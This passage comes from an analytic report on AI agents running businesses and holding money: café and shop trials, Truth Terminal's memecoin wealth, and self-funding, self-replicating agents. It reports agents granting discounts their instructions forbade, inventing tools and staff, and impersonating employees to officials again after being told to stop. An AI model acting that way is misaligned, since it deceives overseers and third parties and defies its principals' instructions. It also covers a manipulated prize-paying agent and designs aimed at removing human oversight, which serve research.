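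By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how differently it would run the café. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak recalls in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) that the earlier Mona was flexible and rarely pushed. He says the new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. On the day of the reporter's visit, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to let the driver in.

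A newer OpenAI model was in charge by November, but the café still did not make a profit. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that Mona noticed pastries going to waste in the summer and stopped ordering fresh food altogether. This cut waste almost to nothing, but the only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

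### The accounts

The figures for the two businesses are patchy, and those for the café come from three different moments.

| Business and date | Revenue | Suppliers and other costs | Model costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's shop, spring 2026 | No firm figure | No firm figure | No firm figure | No firm figure, from a budget of $100,000 |
| Mona's café, May 2026 | Over $5,700 since opening | Over $21,700 in total, by calculation | No separate figure | Under $5,000, from a budget of over $21,000 |
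| Mona's café, June 2026 | No firm figure | No firm figure | No firm figure | 18,486 kronor (about $1,700), from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) |
| Mona's café, November 2026 | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | No firm figure | Equal to or above revenue on many days | No firm figure |

The May revenue and balance figures come from the Associated Press (2026), which noted that much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs. The spending total assumes that sales revenue was added to the budget. Nextgov/FCW saw the June balance on a screen on the café's wall. That balance starts from a larger sum than the Associated Press gave, perhaps because it counts from 15 March, a month before the café opened.

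Set-up costs could reasonably explain the café's losses in May. They explained them less convincingly in June, when the balance was still falling, by 715 kronor on the morning of the reporter's visit, and very little by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the fees for Mona's language model matched or exceeded the takings. The café had taken more than $200 a day on average in its first weeks, and ten purchases would have to average over $20 each to match that. The lack of customers explains the poor comparison with model fees at least as much as the price of the model does. Even if the model were free, the takings probably wouldn't cover a barista's wages, let alone the rent.

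The 18,486 kronor the café had in June would have lasted less than four weeks at a loss of 715 kronor a day, yet the café was still trading five months later. Either its losses shrank sharply or somebody else was covering them. Andon Labs has a reason to cover losses, because it learns from the experiment regardless of sales. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the company does not regard the café as a commercial venture.

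### Why the agents were so lenient

All these agents were told to make a profit, but most kept giving money away. Claudius gave discounts to people who already had one. Seymour Cash, whose job was to stop this, approved most of the requests it received. Luna could dismiss its employees but would try to work with them first, according to its post about the shop. A barista told Euronews (2026) that Mona was a surprisingly good boss who gave him a lot of freedom.

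In its first account of Project Vend, Anthropic speculated that the discounts resulted from the way developers train language models. It reasoned that a model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to grant customers' requests and make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. By December, it suspected that this helpfulness was behind many of the agents' problems.

Weak memory and poor tools explain much of the agents' poor record, including mistakes that eagerness to please does not explain, such as the order for 3,000 rubber gloves and the use of a payment account that did not exist. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss partly because it had not looked up what they cost. Anthropic reduced such losses by showing it the purchase price, without changing its training. Mona's orders suggest that it had lost track of what was in its stockroom.

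Poor memory doesn't explain the discounts, because an agent needs no memory to turn down the first person who asks for one. Andon Labs saw agents give discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. It tested six language models, from more than one developer, and found all its agents "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please. A cause common to the developers' training explains this better than a fault in one shop's software. The shift from discounts to refunds in phase two is some further evidence for such a cause, since the agents seem to have become lenient with refunds once Anthropic stopped the discounts. But Anthropic counted refunds without relating them to sales, and a growing business would have more refunds anyway.

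In practice the two causes worked together, as training inclined the agents to agree and poor memory made that inclination harder to resist. Andon Labs found that an agent became more sensible when someone reminded it of its profit goal and asked whether its plans were feasible. So the agents could apply the goal, but it influenced them less as messages from customers piled up. Both causes seem to have contributed to Claudius's return to discount codes within days of abolishing them.

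A simpler possible explanation for Mona's leniency is that Andon Labs told it to be easygoing. The café's change of model is still the closest these trials came to testing what causes leniency. The café and its staff stayed the same, and the manager seemed stricter after GPT-5.5 took over. But the evidence for this is mainly one barista's impression, and the café had lost nearly all its money by then, which might make any manager stricter. Simulated vending contests allow a fairer comparison because different models run the same business.

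The agents were lenient towards customers but not always honest. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping basket, and made up technical details when an Andon Labs founder questioned it. Another invented a pricing team with four named members. Andon Labs says that in nearly all the deception it found, the agent made something up to satisfy whoever was asking.

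Mona's emails about an alcohol licence are an exception to that pattern. It wrote to the authorities under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would take a human more seriously. When told to stop, it promised it would, but soon did it again under another employee's name. Mona wasn't trying to acquire more than its task required, since a café may well want an alcohol licence, but this is the clearest case in these trials of an agent putting its goal ahead of an instruction.

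Andon Labs looked for power-seeking in the agents running its vending machines. The agents tried to win customers and enter new markets, as a growing business would, but went no further. None refused maintenance or a shutdown. This evidence is limited because the company was assessing its own product, the automated monitors saw only short stretches of each agent's activity, and the report predates the models that later ran the shop and the café. An agent that sells $50,000 of credit for $1,000 also gives little idea of what a competent one would do with a surplus. Still, nothing in the accounts of these businesses suggests that any agent was hoarding money.

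### Whose money it was

The agents would have had difficulty hoarding money anyway, because the operator legally owned it and could intervene at any time. They had permission to spend, which is the first of the four senses in which an agent can have its own money, but only traces of the other three.

| Agent | Permission to spend | Custody | Claim on profit | Dependence on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
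| Claudius | Yes, but a person completed the purchases | No | Sales added to a balance that it could use for stock | Stated in its prompt, but Anthropic kept it running at a loss |
| Luna | Yes, on a company card with a budget of $100,000 | No | No known rule | A spending limit, with no known rule for shutdown |
| Mona | Yes, through orders and contracts with suppliers | No | No known rule | Mona said so, but the café stayed open despite its losses |

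Claudius came closest to having a claim on its profit. It started with a balance, added to it through sales, and could plan further purchases with the money. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had not promised to leave the earnings in the account, and they could have emptied it or ended the trial at any time.

The threat of going broke was mostly not real. Anthropic warned Claudius of bankruptcy in its prompt, yet after a month of losses gave it better tools, a newer model and more shops. In June, Mona told the reporter from Nextgov/FCW, "We have to make money because otherwise we cannot survive". Grzelczak relayed the questions and answers. Mona also compared profit to oxygen and said it did not want to pursue profit greedily. The café then stayed open for at least five more months without becoming profitable. A human manager with the same results would probably have lost the job, and a café with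 no money beyond its takings would have closed.

The trials also provide limited evidence about selection, because Andon Labs and Anthropic kept unprofitable agents running to learn from them. Lenient agents therefore lost money but were not shut down. If Andon Labs closed Luna's shop, Luna would have no savings to open another, and the company would be left with the lease and unsold stock.

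## AI agents funded by donations and crypto tokens

People can give money to an agent that has no profitable business. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts jokes and obscenities on X, had no product to sell, but in January 2025 its wallet held tokens worth about $43 million on paper. The money came from one venture capitalist and from people who trade memecoins, crypto tokens whose price depends on attention rather than on a business.

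### The $50,000 grant

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talked to each other endlessly. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* describes how their conversation drifted into a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about this and showed it to another model, a version of Meta's openly available Llama. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* reports that Ayrey had fine-tuned (further trained) this model on conversations with a modified Claude Opus.

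The new model began posting on X as Truth Terminal in June 2024. At first it had only a few dozen followers, according to Helm in The Information. Then Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, began to chat and joke with it. Truth Terminal posted that it could use money for a "CPU to call my own", for further training and for a present to its creator, and gave a Bitcoin address. Andreessen sent about $50,000 on 9 July, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. He later called it an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator. Protos argues that he was really giving the money to Ayrey, which is fair, since Ayrey had set up the wallet.

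The request for a computer is weak evidence that the model has a drive to acquire resources, although it resembles the behavior Omohundro predicted. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among the branches of text the model could produce, so he influenced the output. A model that had learned to play an AI longing for freedom would also produce the same request.

### Who made GOAT

An anonymous user created the cryptocurrency GOAT (short for Goatseus Maximus) on Pump.fun, a website for making memecoins, and then tagged the AI agent Truth Terminal on X. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* dates its lowest price, $0.00002, to 10 October 2024. A story spread that month that the agent had used Andreessen's money to launch the coin itself and become rich. Andreessen's own firm credits an anonymous developer with creating the coin in *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen,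 2024), a podcast page subtitled "The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire".

Before GOAT appeared, Truth Terminal had pitched Andreessen a token that only people with a certain level of engagement with the bot could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users responded by "farming" interactions with it, presumably hoping to qualify. Some traders had therefore been waiting months for a coin connected with the bot when GOAT appeared.

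Ayrey also had more control over Truth Terminal than the popular story suggested. DL News reports that he confirmed he controlled its X account and monitored its posts so he could stop it from writing something racist. He said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture. According to Protos, he could also change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reports that the bot could not yet sign transactions, so it had neither custody of the money nor a direct way to spend it.

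### Market value, paper value and cash

Much of the confusion about Truth Terminal's wealth comes from mixing up three amounts. A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The paper value of a holding is that price multiplied by the number of tokens held. The cash a holder could get by selling is usually less than the paper value, because a large sale pushes the price down.

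Many memecoins trade through a liquidity pool, a stock of two currencies that a program exchanges for each other. In a common design, the program sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays the same. Suppose a pool contains 1 million tokens and $100,000, which makes the price 10 cents. If 100 million tokens exist, the market value is $10 million. An agent that owns another million tokens has $100,000 on paper. If it sells them all, the pool will contain 2 million tokens, so it must contain $50,000. Ignoring fees, the agent gets the other $50,000, and the price falls to 2.5 cents. Selling 1 per cent of the supply has reduced the market value from $10 million to $2.5 million.

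The figures for Truth Terminal and GOAT show similar gaps.

| Date | Market value of all GOAT | Paper value of Truth Terminal's wallet | Evidence of what holders could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Just under $300 million | Just over $500,000 | No figure |
| January 2025 | No figure | About $43 million, in more than 500 tokens | A private sale of 15 million Fartcoin |
| November 2025 | No figure | $17,485, perhaps in an old wallet only | No figure |
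| June 2026 | $10.2 million | No figure | About $523,000 in liquidity pools, for all GOAT holders together |
| August 2026 | $14.1 million | No figure | No figure |

The first row comes from Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. At the time, Truth Terminal's wallet was worth about a sixth of one per cent of GOAT's market value, and the Daily Dot traced that money to donations from memecoin traders. The coin peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, which gives a market value of about $1.36 billion.

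By January 2025 traders had sent the wallet hundreds of other tokens. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, puts the total at $43 million but warns that Truth Terminal could not readily sell the tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them. One donated token, BORI, accounted for over $25 million. Prices also moved quickly, and Blockworks saw one donated holding fall from over $7 million to $4.4 million within a day.

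Ayrey tried to avoid the problem by privately selling 15 million of the donated tokens of another memecoin, Fartcoin. At the market price of about $1.45, they would have brought in almost $22 million. The buyer probably paid less, because Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that the sale required the tokens to be "held responsibly". Vasileva gives no sale price. The sale is still the best evidence that Truth Terminal's gifts could be turned into a substantial amount of money, but a person had to negotiate it.

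### What became of the coin and the wallet

In August 2026 CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* showed GOAT 99 per cent below its peak. Two months earlier, Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* listed about 77,000 holders, $52,000 of trading in a day and $523,000 in the trading pools. The pool figure probably counts both GOAT and the currency it trades against, so sellers could have taken out only about half of it. GOAT also trades on other exchanges, so this isn't a strict limit, but the holders as a group could not have sold for anything near $10 million.

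Truth Terminal's wallet is harder to trace. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto agents that claim to invest, lists $17,485 under Truth Terminal's management on 30 November 2025. The other millions may have been moved rather than lost, since Vasileva reports that Ayrey had moved Fartcoin to a new address in January. At that time Truth Terminal held about 0.5 per cent of all GOAT and planned to keep it. If it did, the holding was worth about $70,000 in August 2026, compared with $6.8 million at the coin's peak price.

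Ayrey announced a foundation on 23 January 2025 to manage the wallet and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes the foundation as a temporary structure, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Pandey writes in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (2025) that the foundation could hire staff and buy graphics processors. Taxes were a more immediate reason for creating it. Vasileva writes that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value.

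The legal arrangement seems unfinished. In July 2026, Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* noted that the project's official wiki still listed a "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term goal. In the meantime, any spending on the agent's behalf depends on people. Truth Terminal has one advantage over Luna. It runs on a fine-tuned version of an openly available model, so its keepers could use the money to run exact copies of it without a model developer's permission.

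### Why traders give tokens to an agent

Anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address, so the traders didn't need Truth Terminal's consent. They may also have hoped to profit from their gifts. Suppose a trader owns 10 million tokens of an obscure coin at 1 cent each, worth $100,000 on paper, and sends a tenth of them to an agent with a large following. If the agent posts about the coin and the price doubles, the trader's remaining 9 million tokens are worth $180,000 on paper.

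A trader who gives an agent a share *g* of a holding in a coin comes out ahead on paper once the coin's price has risen by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *g*). For a gift of a tenth, a rise of just over 11 per cent is enough. The price can rise without the agent's endorsement if other people see the gift on the blockchain and start talking about it. The trader can then sell to new buyers, who will lose money if attention moves elsewhere.

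The token's price depends on people talking about the agent, even if what they say is false. GOAT's price jumped when an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had sent an agent bitcoin "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had "spawned" a coin. DL News reports that the token doubled in value by the end of that day, as readers repeated the claim that the bot had created it. Ayrey corrected them, saying that somebody else had made the coin, but it still reached $300 million that week.

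Donors have a reason to prefer an agent that keeps the tokens they give it, because a sale would lower the price and suggest to other holders that the agent had lost interest. This comes close to rewarding hoarding. But an agent can't use tokens it can't sell to pay for its computing, let alone for a copy of itself, and in Truth Terminal's case, Ayrey and his advisers decided what to keep.

A small group of traders took most of the gains. Yu and colleagues examined 287,946 wallets that had held the token associated with Truth Terminal. About 36 per cent had made money and 54 per cent had lost it, and the median result was a loss of one cent. The top 1 per cent of winners took 78 per cent of the profit. The wallets were $24.1 million ahead overall in February 2026, but that total is less reliable than the percentages because the biggest loss, $96.8 million, was four times as large and came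 from a wallet that may well belong to an exchange.

The study also found that Truth Terminal's own treasury, which was full of gifted tokens, had made a loss, but this may be a result of the method. Yu and colleagues could not distinguish gifts from purchases, so they counted every token that arrived as if the wallet had bought it at that day's price. Truth Terminal could therefore show a loss on tokens it had received for free.

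### Freysa and Lobstar Wilde

Freysa was an AI agent that raised money through a game, released by its developers on 22 November 2024, in which people paid to send it messages and tried to persuade it to hand over a prize. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, counted 482 messages from 195 participants and noted that anyone could inspect the agent's code and instructions. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. By that formula, the players paid about $53,000 in total. Under the rules, 70 per cent of the fees went into the prize, which had reached $47,316 when a player finally persuaded Freysa to pay it out.

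The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the payout as harm to property. That seems too severe for a game whose players all paid for the chance to take the money. Freysa's income depended on its performance, since each refusal left the game open for another paid message. But Freysa was never free to use the prize money, and its earnings stopped when somebody won.

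Lobstar Wilde had more freedom with its money than Truth Terminal and lost much of it within days. On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply and arranged for it to receive fees from the coin. Unlike Truth Terminal, the agent could make payments and had an income that didn't require it to sell its tokens.

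Lobstar Wilde often sent small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help. On 22 February a user said his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and asked for 4 SOL, then worth a little over $300. The agent tried to send him roughly that much, according to SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings*, but instead sent all its LOBSTAR, more than 52 million tokens.

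Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the gift at about $442,000, while ForkLog puts it at about $250,000. The recipient sold part of it for about $40,000. The cause is also unclear. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, describes a software error that multiplied the intended amount by a thousand. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that wiped the agent's record of its balance but left the wallet working, so the agent mistook its whole holding for a small recent purchase. That would resemble Mona's repeated orders for the café, except that there was no supplier to take the goods back.

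The mistake was good publicity for the memecoin, though one on this scale would probably ruin a shop. Whale Alert reports that LOBSTAR later rose by about 32 per cent, while *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) reports a rise of 190 per cent. *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* mentions speculation on X that the gift was a stunt, but an honest mistake would raise the price just as well. If trading increased along with the price, the mistake would also have raised the agent's income from fees.

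### The market in agent tokens

After GOAT, developers began to sell tokens alongside agents from the start. ElizaOS, the toolkit for building crypto agents, grew out of ai16z, a project named after Andreessen's firm. The project sold a token to raise money for an AI trading agent. According to Yu and colleagues, the token's market value peaked at $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025. The fund that the token was meant to represent never held more than $23 million, so buyers at the peak were paying over a hundred times the value of its assets. By the end of November 2025, the fund held $138,957.

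Virtuals Protocol, the other big platform, made this routine. A developer creates an agent and issues a token for it, which starts trading on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase. Buyers must pay in the platform's own token, VIRTUAL, so demand for any agent's token also supports the platform. Developers had launched over 17,000 agents this way by September 2025. Other projects, such as Spore.fun, made agents' survival depend on the tokens they issued.

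The platform has kept its value much better than the agents on it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) puts VIRTUAL's market value at $409 million, about 90 per cent of the total for the 13 projects with listed tokens that it examined. That leaves about $45 million for the other twelve combined, and most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million each. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) gives a much larger total of $16.0 billion for 979 AI-related tokens, but such lists include many projects that sell computing power or data, so they are a poor measure of the money behind agents. The same survey set aside 216 AI memecoins worth $497 million and another 545 listings that no longer had a market value.

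Yu and colleagues traced 925,323 holders of tokens linked to 11 agent projects, most of them built with ElizaOS, and found that about 62 per cent had lost money. The holders' combined loss was $191.7 million in February 2026, although the top 1 per cent of the winners had gained $1.81 billion. The agent tokens had fallen by an average of 93 per cent from their peaks, whereas SOL fell by 54 per cent at worst over the study period. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, which may be why they describe the market as immature rather than fundamentally flawed. Their employer's interest in crypto also makes these unflattering figures more believable.

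It is also unclear how much trading the agents did themselves, so a token could be worth millions because of an agent that did little more than post. Of ten prominent projects in the study, only three actively traded with pooled funds. Even for those three, as with x402 payments, the blockchain doesn't show whether a program or a person made the trades. The team behind ElizaOS told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that few agents on its platform were advanced enough to trade.

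It is unknown how many of these agents had revenue apart from token trading. Yu and colleagues measured the agents' funds and the returns to token holders, but not sales to customers. Four of their ten projects, including the investment service Giza, worked through users' own wallets and might charge for this, but any fees would normally go to the company that runs the service. Virtuals has a system that lets agents sell services to each other and holds the payment until the work is done, and *Toward Web 4.0* credits this system with part of the platform's success. Even with such a system, an agent may not earn enough to pay for its computing, and the typical seller on x402 did not.

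An agent that depends on a token can also lose its income and its savings at the same time. The prices of agent tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other, around the start of 2025, and then collapsed together. An agent that had kept its savings in its own token, or in those of other agents, would have lost most of them just as donations and trading fees dried up. To survive on gifts, it would have had to sell its tokens early and hold dollars or SOL, against the wishes of the people who were giving it tokens.

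## Agents that must earn enough to keep running

Mona's café in Stockholm stayed open at a loss because Andon Labs was willing to pay for it. Other developers have set up agents that are supposed to run without a backer. Each agent starts with a small sum of money, pays for its own language model and server, and stops when the money runs out.

The arrangement doesn't require cryptocurrency. *Day 2/90*, by AgentForge, describes an agent whose operator gave it a server, access to Claude and 90 days to bring in $300 a month, its running cost. If it falls short, a scheduled command will shut the server down. On the second day it had earned nothing, and its only subscriber was probably the operator. An operator can decide not to carry out such a threat. Anthropic warned Claudius that it could go bankrupt, but kept it running despite its losses. An agent that pays its bills from its own wallet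 is at greater risk, because it stops when the money runs out unless somebody decides to rescue it.

### What it takes to break even

Qu and colleagues split the cost side of their condition for self-funding into five parts:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is again the expected revenue. Inference means running the language model, and retries are the attempts that fail.

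The menu agent might have a harder month than the one in which it made $1,200. In this example, cheaper rivals have forced its price down from $20 to $10, and restaurants pay only for menus they accept. The agent gets 100 orders. Each attempt costs $6 in model calls and $1 in tools and printing, the server costs $80, and each payment costs 20 cents in fees. Normally, 10 of every 100 attempts fail.

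| | Normal month | Model calls at half price | Half the jobs fail | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menus accepted | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Revenue | $900 | $900 | $500 | $500 |
| Inference | $540 | $270 | $300 | $150 |
| Tools and printing | $90 | $90 | $50 | $50 |
| Hosting | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Transactions | $18 | $18 | $10 | $10 |
| Failed attempts | $70 | $40 | $350 | $200 |
| Surplus or loss | +$102 | +$402 | −$290 | +$10 |

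Halving the price of model calls roughly quadruples the surplus. When half the jobs fail, the agent spends almost as much as usual but takes in $400 less. The share of attempts that customers must accept for the agent to break even is

(cost per attempt + hosting ÷ number of attempts) ÷ (price − payment fee)

which here is $7.80 ÷ $9.80, or about 80 per cent. With model calls at half price, it falls to about 49 per cent.

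The condition doesn't include the cost of human labor, which Andon Labs' businesses used a lot of. This fits Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign agent as one that needs no ongoing human help. But if an agent still needs help, leaving out that cost makes its finances look better than they are.

Meeting the condition on average also doesn't guarantee survival if the agent stops when its wallet is empty. Suppose half the menu agent's jobs fail in one month out of six. It gains $102 in each of five months and loses $290 in the other, an average gain of about $37 a month. But if its wallet holds less than $290 when the bad month begins, the agent stops. If it has been sending every surplus to Ines and has no reserve, it stops in its first bad month unless she covers the loss.

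An agent that must earn enough to keep running has to save some of its profit just to do its job. This isn't hoarding as long as the reserve is no larger than the agent needs to get through bad months, though an outsider would find it hard to judge how much that is.

### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues arrange agents in four levels, and breaking even is part of the test for level 2.

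- **Level 1:** A person supplies the accounts, the computing and the money, and can end the agent by withdrawing them.
- **Level 2:** The agent controls its own funds, buys the services it needs and at least breaks even. It still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever controls that can stop it.
- **Level 3:** The agent can pay for copies of itself on other hosts, and new copies start faster than anyone shuts down the old ones.
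- **Level 4:** The agent can also change its methods and its own code when prices or rules change, and so carry on without its developer.

Claudius, Luna and Mona were all at level 1. Many agents with wallets have the technical means to reach level 2, since they can receive money and buy model calls with it, for instance through x402. But level 2 also requires breaking even, and none of the agents described here has published audited accounts showing that it did. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They describe Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial attempts, and note that most such agents are fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually a memecoin.

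### Automaton

Developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton on 17 February 2026 as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, which reproduces the announcement, gives Wen's age as 21. Anyone can download the software. When someone starts it, it creates a wallet and asks for a name, a first instruction and its creator's address.

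According to the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent's balance determines how it runs. With enough credit, it uses the most capable models. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. Close to zero, it makes as few model calls as it can and looks for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops.

Switching to a cheaper model may not keep a struggling agent running, because a weaker model will probably fail at more jobs. If the menu agent paid half price for model calls but failed at half its jobs, its surplus would be $10, compared with $102 in a normal month.

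A successful Automaton agent uses its surplus to pay for another agent. It rents a server, puts money in the new agent's wallet and writes its first instruction. Conway Research sets no threshold for success and doesn't mention agents paying profits to their creators, so in principle an agent could spend everything it earns on itself and the agents it creates. Of the revenue-sharing arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe, this is closest to separate wallets, which bring the developer no income. But Wen's project also sells the agents servers and access to models through a service called Conway Cloud, so it could make money even from agents that spend their starting balance and earn nothing.

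The software includes a command that lets the creator add money to the agent's wallet (the documentation's example is $5). So the claim that an agent can survive only by doing honest work that people pay for is not quite true of the software either. An agent could keep running for months on such top-ups, so calling it self-funding would require evidence that its income came from customers.

Automaton also gives every agent three rules that the agent cannot edit and its offspring inherit. The first, never to harm anyone, takes priority over survival, and the second forbids spam and scams. An agent may still disobey a rule that it cannot edit, because agents do not always follow their instructions. Andon Labs, for example, found that its agents gave discounts that their instructions had forbidden.

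Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected soon after the announcement. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that he thought it was bad for the world to put more distance between people and AI, which lengthens the delay before people can intervene. He said Ethereum's purpose was to free people, not to create something else that acts freely while people's own situation stays the same or gets worse. He also pointed out that the supposedly sovereign agents run on models from highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

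The last point is right about most Automaton agents, since the models on offer included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose providers could refuse to serve the agents. It is a weaker objection to self-funding agents in general, because an agent could run an openly available model, as Truth Terminal does. The worry about distance applies whichever model the agent uses. An operator who pays a monthly bill has a regular reason to check what the agent is doing and whether it is worth the money, and self-funding removes that reason.

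None of this coverage gives independent evidence that an Automaton agent covered its costs. Conway Research describes what the software is designed to do but gives no earnings figures. Cryptoast and Pplware report the idea and the dispute, but neither includes financial accounts.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun tied both survival and reproduction to money. A team from Phala Network, which rents out computing in protected hardware, launched the experiment in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied its agents for four months and interviewed two of its developers. Each agent issued a memecoin and was to pay Phala's rental fees from the proceeds. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent created offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how often they posted on X. If the coin missed the deadline, for example 14 days, the agent was to destroy itself and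 leave any remaining money to a common fund.

The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six agents, four agents and one agent. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants had stopped. The original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

At least three of those 13 agents must have reached the $500,000 threshold, because three of the later generations had offspring, but they stopped soon afterwards. As with GOAT, a high market value doesn't guarantee cash, and a few days of excitement about a coin don't cover the next month's rental fees. The survivor's balance is also weak evidence that it can fund itself, since the money probably came from a token launched during a boom, and one windfall can cover a long run of losses.

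The agents also faced snipers, traders and bots that watched the wallets used to pay for new coins and bought up the cheap early supply as soon as a coin appeared. This left little for the ordinary buyers the new agent needed. The developers released a patch that prepared seven launches and kept the one snipers had touched least, but ordinary buyers complained about that too. A later version launched coins in random stages and published a coin's address only once the early buying looked genuine.

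Spore.fun gives only weak evidence about what a market would select. Its developers themselves rewrote the code to defend against snipers, and they kept a switch that could shut down any agent. Hu and Rong found that public attention could matter more to a new agent's prospects than any of its settings.

The agents' attitudes didn't come from those settings either. Adam and Eve ran on the same language model with identical code, but about two weeks of different conversations on X made their attitudes diverge. When a developer proposed letting the public help design their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement, while Eve welcomed the idea. The developers then planned different rules for the two lines. Eve's descendants were to set aside fixed shares of their funds for running costs and for a payment to the parent. A market can favour a disposition over several generations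 only if offspring inherit it reliably, and the most striking difference between these two agents came from whom they happened to talk to.

### What an agent could earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a better guide than memecoins to what agents could earn by working. It tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the best score, 15.8 per cent, within eight months. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported an earlier count of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.

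Whether an agent can support itself depends on project prices as well as these scores. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median project price of $200 and a mean of $632.60. If clients pay only for work they accept, Fable 5 would take in an average of $31.60 per attempt at $200 projects and about $100 per attempt at the mean price. The Center for AI Safety allowed it up to $150 of model use per project. Opus 4.8, with a $50 limit, would take in about $53 per attempt at the mean price, so the weaker model may be closer to breaking even.

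The calculation is rough. The limits were set high enough that few projects would reach them, so average spending was presumably lower. Multiplying by the mean price also assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That assumption may be reasonable, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took human professionals longer.

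An agent could improve its odds of earning enough by accepting only the kinds of work it is good at. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but can't reliably transcribe music. Judging its own finished work would be harder for an agent. The Center built an automated judge from a leading model and adjusted it to match human judgments of earlier models' work. The automated judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. One good-looking architectural image came from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client had asked for. An agent that can't spot work like this will keep sending it to clients and will lose money when they refuse to pay.

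Qu and colleagues complain that few tests count both revenue and cost, and the Remote Labor Index only partly does so. Scale Labs publishes a measure of cost savings, but it scores a failed project as a saving of zero. The measure therefore leaves out losses such as the $50 a freelancer might spend on a job that is rejected.
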